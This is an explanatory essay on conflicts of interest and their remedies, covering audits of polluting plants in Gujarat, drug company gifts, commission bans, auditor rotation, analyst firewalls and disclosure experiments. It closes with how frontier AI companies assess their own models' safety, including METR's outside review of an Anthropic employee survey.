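In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the board could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

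Auditors and plant representatives interviewed for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

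The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new scheme, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. In the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

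Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. At these plants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

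Under the new scheme, the rate of false compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to around 5 percent. Some auditors still seem to have shaded their figures, since 39 percent of their particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance.

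The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent when it was only slightly over. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants outside the scheme. Capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

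Inspecting plants more often was less effective. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a related experiment in which government inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. Plants received more citations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

#### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought the changes depended on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone checks the work. A randomly assigned auditor on a low fee may not be able to afford the measurements.

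There is some evidence that the bonus helped. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the bonus started on the same date for everyone, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

The original misreporting looks largely deliberate. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking one knows that it is invented, so sincere bias can't explain such readings. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower under the new scheme, so the scheme did not work just by attracting more honest firms. That difference alone doesn't rule out sincere bias, which could also depend on who pays.

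The experiment is therefore strong evidence that better incentives reduce knowing misconduct, and weaker evidence that they reduce sincere bias. Back-checks work because an engineer can measure the pollution again. Nobody can do the same for an auditor's estimate of a doubtful debt, or for a judgment that an AI model is safe enough to release. Random assignment and central payment don't need a measurable right answer, so they could help with sincere bias too, but the experiment does not show how well they would work alone.

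#### What India adopted

The pollution board approved similar reforms for the whole state in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their version cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors after more than two years.

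India's national rules are less clear. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors. But the duties they list for auditors also include audits assigned by a project's owner, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. Depending on the guidelines, some plants could again choose and pay their own auditors.

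### Limits on gifts and sales visits

Many American teaching hospitals have restricted gifts from drug companies and visits by their sales representatives. In a 2017 JAMA paper, Larkin, Ang and colleagues compared 2,126 physicians at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar physicians elsewhere. After the restrictions, the average market share of promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3 percent, and the share of unpromoted drugs rose.

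That is a relative fall of about 9 percent, close to the rise that Carey and colleagues found after a first payment. The centers were not randomly chosen, so other changes there may have contributed. Stricter policies seemed to work better. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centers that restricted both gifts and visits and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight remaining centers.

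Gift restrictions during medical training may have a lasting effect. In a 2013 BMJ study, Marissa King and colleagues found that physicians who had attended medical schools with such restrictions were less likely to prescribe two of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs than physicians who had attended the same schools before the restrictions.

The evidence on state laws is weaker. Massachusetts restricted payments in 2009 but relaxed the rules in 2012 to allow modest meals at company presentations. *Industry payments and physicians prescriptions* (2021) compares it with New York, which had no such restrictions. In New York, a 1 percent increase in payments was associated with a 0.01 to 0.04 percent increase in the quantity of drugs prescribed. In Massachusetts, the increase was 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points smaller in two of the three statistical models, while the third showed no significant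 difference. The data start in 2014, so they cover only the relaxed version of the law. The comparison also shows only how closely prescribing followed payments, not whether the law reduced prescribing overall.

A ban can also reduce useful prescribing, since Grennan and colleagues' results suggest that company meals led physicians to prescribe statins to some patients who needed them.

### Bans on commissions

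Britain banned commissions on new investment advice at the end of 2012, and advisers now have to agree on a fee with the client. The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages and complex insurance in 2013 and extended the ban to investment services a year later. Australia's ban became compulsory in July 2013.

The British ban on commissions seems to have changed what advisers sold. A 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, found that sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or nothing. Product charges fell by at least as much as the old commissions, but some clients paid more for the advice itself. The review had no control group, and Britain raised the qualifications it required of advisers at the same time.

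As with the Indian insurance agents, belief in the products alone can't explain such a quick change. Some advisers may have knowingly recommended products for the commission, and others may have looked at the alternatives more carefully once they had no stake. The ban probably did less to change beliefs that advisers already held, such as the Canadian advisers' faith in actively managed funds, which lasted after they left the industry.

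People with small savings may have lost access to advice. The *Financial Advice Market Review*, by the FCA and the British Treasury (2016), reports that the share of advisory firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. About two-thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice in 2014–15, up from around 40 percent three years earlier. Some of those buyers may have been better off without commission-driven advice, so a fall in advice does not necessarily mean that savers were worse off.

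Conflicts of interest in financial advice persisted after Australia banned commissions. Large financial companies owned both advisory firms and the funds those firms recommended, so they could profit from a sale without paying a commission. In *Financial advice: Vertically integrated institutions and conflicts of interest* (2018), the Australian regulator examined five of these companies. Their own products made up 21 percent of the products on their approved lists but received 68 percent of clients' money. The law also let advisers keep collecting commissions on older investments until 2021, which gave them a reason to leave clients in those investments.

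The number of Australian advisers later fell from about 28,000 in early 2019 to fewer than 16,000. New exam and degree requirements probably explain much of the decline, so it is not a good measure of the commission ban's effect.

### Changing the auditor

Rotation replaces the audit firm, or only the partner in charge, after a fixed number of years. A new auditor has no earlier decisions to defend, which should interrupt the gradual growth of bias that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe. But a new auditor knows less about the client and may miss things a predecessor would have caught.

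Under rotation, the client still pays the auditor. Suppose a company pays €100,000 a year for its audit and must change audit firms after nine years. An auditor who upsets the client in the first year risks losing €800,000 in future fees, but by the ninth year has none left to lose. If future fees cause bias, the bias should be worst in the first year, when the auditor also knows least about the client.

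Italy has the longest record of mandatory rotation, having required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Auditors served three-year terms and could stay for up to nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), found better audits in the final term, as expected if the prospect of future fees biases auditors. A 2015 study by Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm. New auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year, though they charged 16 percent less. Neither study can separate the effect of losing future fees from that of getting to know the client.

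Since 2016, European Union law has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it uses joint auditors. These limits leave plenty of time for an auditor and client to develop a close relationship. A short limit isn't enough either, since auditors in Gujarat invented pollution readings while a three-year limit was in force.

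The United States requires a company's lead audit partner to change every five years, but not its audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of firm rotation in 2002, when Congress was reforming auditing after Enron. Congress did not adopt it. The American audit regulator considered the idea again in 2011 and dropped it after strong opposition.

Changing the audit partner but not the firm keeps much of the firm's knowledge of the client. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), found that companies discovered more errors in past accounts after a new partner took over, but they found no change in how often new errors occurred. This suggests that a new partner helps to find old mistakes, but it is less clear that the change prevents new ones, perhaps because the new partner works for the same firm and has the same reason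 to keep the client.

### Separating stock analysts from bankers

In 2003 and 2004, twelve investment banks settled charges that they had published flattering research to win business from the companies they rated. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) puts the total cost at more than $1.4 billion. Some of the bias was clearly conscious. Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst, had privately disparaged internet stocks that his firm recommended.

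The settlement created a firewall, a rule that separates the people who make a judgment from the part of the firm that profits from it. Bankers and analysts could communicate directly only in a few listed situations, often with a compliance officer present. New industry-wide rules placed weaker limits on this contact.

#### What happened to the ratings

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) examined the settlement and the industry-wide rules together. Favorable ratings became less common, and analysts whose employer had a banking relationship with a company were no longer more likely to rate it favorably, but they were still reluctant to rate it poorly. An analyst could avoid both unjustified praise and an angry client by choosing a neutral rating.

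Ratings also became less informative overall. Suppose analysts used to rate 90 of 100 stocks "buy" and the 10 worst "hold", so investors learned to treat "hold" as a warning. If analysts now rate 45 stocks "buy", 50 "hold" and 5 "sell", investors learn more from a "buy" than before, but much less from a "hold". Many firms had also replaced five rating levels with three, which left less room for distinctions between stocks.

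Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, compared the banks in the settlement with other banks, using a broader measure of banking relationships. They found that the bias fell substantially at the settlement banks but persisted at the others. The industry-wide rules applied to both groups, so those rules alone do not seem to have been enough. The firewall may explain the difference, but so may the fines and bad publicity, which affected the same banks.

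#### The end of the settlement's firewall

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. The SEC agreed to end the remaining ones on December 5, 2025, after the banks asked to be released from them (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A federal court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, president of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's Rule 2241 now governs conflicts of interest in stock research at all American brokerage firms.

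Rule 2241 still requires barriers between research and banking. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. But there is no longer a general ban on unsupervised conversations. *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists contacts that the banks considered harmless but the settlement prohibited. For example, bankers could not ask analysts for the dial-in details of a public call or listen silently while an analyst talked to a company's managers.

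Asking for a phone number is probably harmless. Listening in is more doubtful if the concern is sincere bias, because even a silent banker reminds the analyst which client the bank wants to please. The agents in the E-Settle experiments favored their clients without being told to.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticized the change in The Wall Street Journal. Cook replied that the firewall had not stopped analysts at several settlement banks from improperly soliciting business in a 2014 share offering. This shows that the firewall was imperfect but doesn't establish that it was useless, and Cook was defending the rules of the organization he runs. Corwin and colleagues' results are a reason for concern because they suggest that industry-wide rules left the bias in place at banks outside the settlement. But FINRA has strengthened those rules since they were introduced, so the old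 results may not predict the effects of the change.

Another SEC rule requires analysts to certify that their research is truthful and that nobody paid them for a specific recommendation. Like the accountants' code of ethics, this rule does not catch bias that people don't know they have.

#### Who paid for research afterward

Banking revenue had helped pay for stock research, so separating the two left research short of money. IR Impact reports growth in independent research firms and in research sponsored by the companies being covered. Sponsored research recreates the conflict of interest more directly. Cook cites a 2022 SEC staff study that found shrinking coverage, especially of smaller companies, but attributes the decline to several causes.

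The benefits may also have been uneven. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of analysts' top picks, which found that recommendations improved after the settlement for institutional investors but not for ordinary ones.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
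| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses | Randomized experiment with 473 plants in Gujarat | False compliance fell by about 80 percent; pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations | About $1,300 per plant; needs a result that someone can check |
| Limits on gifts and sales visits | Comparison of physicians at 19 medical centers with others | Promoted drugs' market share fell by 1.67 points | May remove useful reminders |
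| Commission bans | British sales before and after the ban | Fewer sales of products that had paid high commissions | Less advice for small savers; firms can still favor their own products |
| Audit firm rotation | Italian audits under a nine-year limit | Better audits in the final term | Weaker audits after a change of firm |
| Audit partner rotation | American companies before and after a change of partner | More old errors found; no clear change in new ones | The firm still depends on the client |
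| Firewall between analysts and bankers | Comparison of settlement banks with other banks | Bias fell substantially at the settlement banks | Less informative ratings; possibly less research on small companies |

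## Disclosure, warnings and ethics training as remedies

Disclosure, warnings and ethics training cost less than most of the reforms regulators have tried, because they leave the payment in place and rely on people to correct a bias once they know about it. The client has to make the correction after a disclosure, and the professional has to make it after a warning or a training course.

Cain argues in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure works only if clients can estimate how far the conflict of interest has shifted the advice and adjust for it, and if disclosure does not create new problems that clients fail to correct. Even the estimate is difficult, since the E-Settle agents badly underestimated their own bias and a client knows less than the adviser does.

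The adjustment is difficult too, because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, with $100 prizes to encourage accuracy. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

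### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran the best-known test of disclosure with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned up to $5 for accuracy. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

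One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only half of their estimators were told this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
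| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators moved only about $2.50 further away from the advice, a change that could be due to chance. Their average error grew by 30 percent. Their earnings fell by about a fifth, a result just short of statistical significance.

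When the conflict was disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were least accurate. Students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice raised the average toward the correct figure while the guesses spread out around it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether discounting biased advice helps.

Cain and his colleagues had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if the conflict was hidden and $255,394 if they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators earned less with disclosure. In a later replication, disclosure also made the advice more biased, but there was little sign that it made estimators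 less accurate.

Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect clients to discount their advice. They may also feel that misleading a client is more acceptable once the client has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. In follow-up experiments, some advisers did exaggerate more after disclosure, but a smaller group exaggerated less. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer, since people judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first.

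The coin experiment is better evidence about deliberate exaggeration than about sincere bias. Advisers who disclosed their conflict suggested values $7.10 above their own private estimates, whereas the E-Settle agents privately believed roughly what they told their clients. An adviser who believes the advice has no reason to exaggerate it further just because the client knows about the commission.

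Cain and Banker (2020) make a related criticism of experiments in which disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, they argue that these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, so the results may not apply to medicine, where much of the bias is unintentional. A patient looking for signs of dishonesty may find none in a sincerely biased physician and trust the advice too much.

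### When disclosure backfires and when it helps

Disclosure can make people follow advice they distrust. In experiments for Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure*, participants chose between two die rolls, one of which had prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers got a prize only if the participant chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 percent of participants complied if they did not know about the conflict, and 81 percent complied if the adviser disclosed it.

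Participants who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down. Refusing could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or denying them a favor. Participants complied much less often when they learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. Letting them choose in private or take time to think also helped.

A disclosure that avoids this pressure may still have little effect. In a randomized trial at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) had the hospital write to patients before their appointments about physicians' financial ties to industry. More than half of the patients who got the letter later knew about the ties, but the letter didn't reduce patients' trust in their physicians or make them more likely to miss the appointment. Some may have had good reason to stay with their physicians, since a patient can't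 easily tell from a payment whether another physician would be better.

Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped others estimate how many dots in a grid were filled. When advisers could not avoid a bonus for high estimates, their advice was 29 dots too high if the bonus was not disclosed and 92 dots too high if it was. In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Sixty-three percent accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden, but 33 percent did when they would have to disclose it.

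Average advice in the second experiment was therefore 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. The share of clients who came within 10 dots of the answer rose from 14 to 35 percent. Clients could do better without getting better at correcting for bias, because the advice was less biased. This remedy suits physicians better than auditors, because an auditor can't turn down the audit fee the way a physician can turn down a lunch.

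Professional norms also seem to influence how disclosure affects bias. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose professions often tell them to put clients first. Among people playing the role of adviser, it tended to reduce bias in medical advice but increase it in financial advice, where they expected advisers to be self-interested. The students in the coin-jar experiment had no professional norms to remember, so their results may understate how well disclosure works among working professionals.

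### Public reports of payments to physicians

The American law on reporting drug company payments could work similarly, by making physicians reluctant to accept money their patients can look up. The government first put the reports online in September 2014.

*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2024), which covers ten states, found that payments for meals fell significantly after the law. The Credentialing Resource Center's *Fewer physicians accepting industry payments, but payment values stay steady* describes a JAMA study that found fewer physicians accepted payments but the total value did not fall. The average recipient must therefore have received more.

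Earlier state laws had a similar effect. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that in states that published payments, payments fell for physicians who accepted less than $100 but rose for those who accepted more. Reporting seems to deter physicians who have only a casual relationship with a company, but not those who would lose the most by ending theirs.

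*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) tracked payments to 50,000 physicians for 16 diabetes brands over 29 months and found no significant change on average when the payment data went online. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for physicians who prescribed heavily. But companies and physicians knew the data would be published, so some may have changed their behavior beforehand.

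#### Effects on prescribing

The most detailed evidence on prescribing comes from a 2009 Massachusetts law. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes a study in which Chao and Larkin compared more than 2,700 physicians at the state's academic medical centers with nearly 2,600 in four other states. Over two years, the Massachusetts physicians wrote about 4 percent fewer prescriptions for marketed drugs, a reduction of 135,000. Those who received the most from companies showed no significant change.

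Physicians near the state's borders also prescribed less than their neighbors in other states. *Let the Sunshine In* found declines in prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Generic prescriptions fell along with branded ones, so the law did more than move patients to cheaper versions. Some of the lost prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful.

Publicity probably did not cause all of this, because Massachusetts restricted gifts in the same year. *From symbolism to substance* cites one study in which disclosure laws had negligible effects on branded prescribing in Maine and West Virginia, and another in which gift bans had larger effects than disclosure alone. Together, the state results suggest that reporting alone changes prescribing only a little.

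### Telling litigants about the bias, or making them argue against themselves

If clients can't correct for a bias, perhaps the biased person can. Babcock and colleagues tested this idea with the motorcycle case. In earlier work, they had told some participants about the self-serving bias before bargaining. The warning reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed settlements. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune, just as many physicians think drug company gifts don't influence them.

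The researchers then had each side read the file and list the weaknesses in its own case. Of these pairs, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs that bargained without the exercise. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by an average of $4,676, less than a quarter of the gap in the other pairs, and their legal fees were half as high.

The exercise may have worked because it gave people a specific task. People who are only told about a bias still have to guess its size, but having to list weaknesses makes them look again at evidence they would otherwise discount, as the student interns in the theft case did.

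The instructions may also have helped by leading some participants to simply move their guesses in the suggested direction. Plaintiffs read that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants read the opposite. A group that read the same instructions but wrote no list would have shown how much the list itself contributed. In Spamann's experiment with law students, role-induced bias persisted despite an attempt to reduce it, so the benefit seen here may not carry over to every kind of dispute.

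An auditor could similarly write down the best reasons to reject a client's estimate before accepting it. But the litigants lost money when their bias prevented a settlement, whereas an auditor's bias may help the auditor keep the client. The auditor therefore has less reason to take the exercise seriously, and might list a few minor objections and dismiss them.

### Ethics training, codes and pledges

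Ethics training seems to reduce misconduct. In 2010, a qualifying exam for American investment advisers replaced some of its questions on rules and ethics with technical ones. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more questions on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

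The Canadian advisers who believed in expensive funds would probably have passed an ethics exam honestly and kept recommending those funds. Training them to compare fees and returns might help their clients more than ethics training would.

Professional codes have the same limitation when they forbid only what people do knowingly, but reminding people of a code may still help. Bank employees in the Netherlands must swear an oath to put customers' interests first. For *The Banker's Oath and Financial Advice* (2023), Weitzel and Kirchler sent trained testers to Dutch financial advisers. Advisers were less likely to put the bank's interests first when the tester mentioned the oath. The study shows the effect of a reminder from a customer, which most real customers would not think to give.

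The wording of a pledge also matters. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 20,000 people in a game where they could earn more by underreporting their income. About half of the oaths made people more honest, and the better ones spelled out which behavior was dishonest. But these players knew their true income, so the result is only weak evidence about whether oaths reduce unconscious bias.

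### The retracted study of signatures

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and data from a car insurer, whose customers seemed to report driving about 10 percent more miles when they signed first. Governments and companies became interested because moving a signature costs almost nothing.

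In 2020, the original researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments, which found that signing at the top of a form did not make people more honest. The following year, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data in the original paper had been fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. In 2023, the blog presented evidence of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments. The claim therefore has no sound support.

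Bazerman co-wrote the retracted paper, the 1997 article on auditors and the E-Settle study. The last two used different data, and the evidence of fabrication does not concern them. Researchers who had no part in the retracted paper, including Engel and Glöckner in Bonn and the team that tested forensic experts, have also found that roles bias judgment. The studies of drug payments, Canadian advisers and Gujarat's pollution auditors don't rely on the signature data either.

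The disclosure experiments are only loosely connected to this research. Sah and Loewenstein cite a 2008 article by Mazar, Amir and Ariely to help explain why advisers might refuse a conflict of interest to prove their own honesty. One experiment in that article found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a large 2018 replication across many laboratories did not find this effect. In their own experiments, Sah and Loewenstein measured how often advisers refused the conflict, so that result would stand even if the explanation were wrong.

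## How AI companies judge the safety of their own models, and who checks them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. The people who test a model usually work for the company that will sell it, as Boeing's authorized representatives did. Some companies now let outsiders check their conclusions, and most of what is known about the quality of those conclusions comes from these checks.

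### Who decides, and what they own

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of the company's founders, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of employees advises the chief executive or a deputy, who decides whether to release a model. The board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities.

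Founders and many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares in their company. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, investors and current and former employees together held 47 percent of it. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity, so the person with the final say does not always have the largest stake. Google DeepMind's staff can receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet also earns money from advertising and other businesses, so delaying one model should cost these employees less than it would cost shareholding staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

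Anthropic sold shares to the public in the fall of 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, calls the sale a "blockbuster IPO". Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the company's board and have no financial interest in the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

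AI companies don't normally publish how much equity their safety staff own, so outsiders can't test whether staff with more equity judge models more leniently.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The best-documented internal judgment is Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, was close to automating AI research. A model that could do this might help build more dangerous successors before anyone knew how to make them safe.

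Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was low because its model Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for those tests to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

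The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50 percent.

Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them again by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

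One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

METR also had several objections to the survey's design. It used "significant" for problems that created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the main conclusion.

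| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered any chance below 50 percent | It could not show that the risk was very low | Significant |
| Employees judged how AI would affect work like theirs | People are often badly calibrated about this | Significant |
| Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk | They may have felt pressure to give a safer answer | Minor |
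| The title and wording presented the survey as a way to rule out the threshold | This may have encouraged low estimates | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | The sample was small | Minor |

As an example of the first problem, the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had thought there was a 45 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher or no chance at all.

The selective follow-up may deserve a harsher rating than METR gave it, because it can distort a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose, for example, that 6 of the 16 respondents believe the model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and answer "unlikely". One of the other 10 also misreads it and gives a worrying answer, so the form shows five worrying answers. If the company contacts only those five, it corrects the one false alarm but misses the two mistakes in the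 other direction, and reports four. Contacting all 16 would have given the correct total of six.

METR saw only summaries of the real follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The argument also had a gap that a perfect survey could not have closed. Ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger Anthropic was worried about, because AI could dramatically speed up research without completely replacing researchers. For example, it could write the code and run the experiments while people chose what to study.

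METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. Some of the reassuring evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's later agreement does not show that the original decision was well supported.

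Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR wrote two versions of the review, one covering the report as it stood and the other covering it with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR left the complaint about the missing answer out of the second version because it expected Anthropic to fix the problem.

Employees' estimates can also be wrong in the other direction. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later suggestion that a model called Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. People who overestimate how much AI helps their daily work would be more likely to say that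 a model can replace a researcher.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

By August 2026, Anthropic was asking how much AI was speeding up research, rather than whether it could replace a junior employee. In its risk report that month, the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

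METR also read a private version of the report, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

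The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the figure was to a doubling, which was a threshold in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already.

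#### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR's team test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

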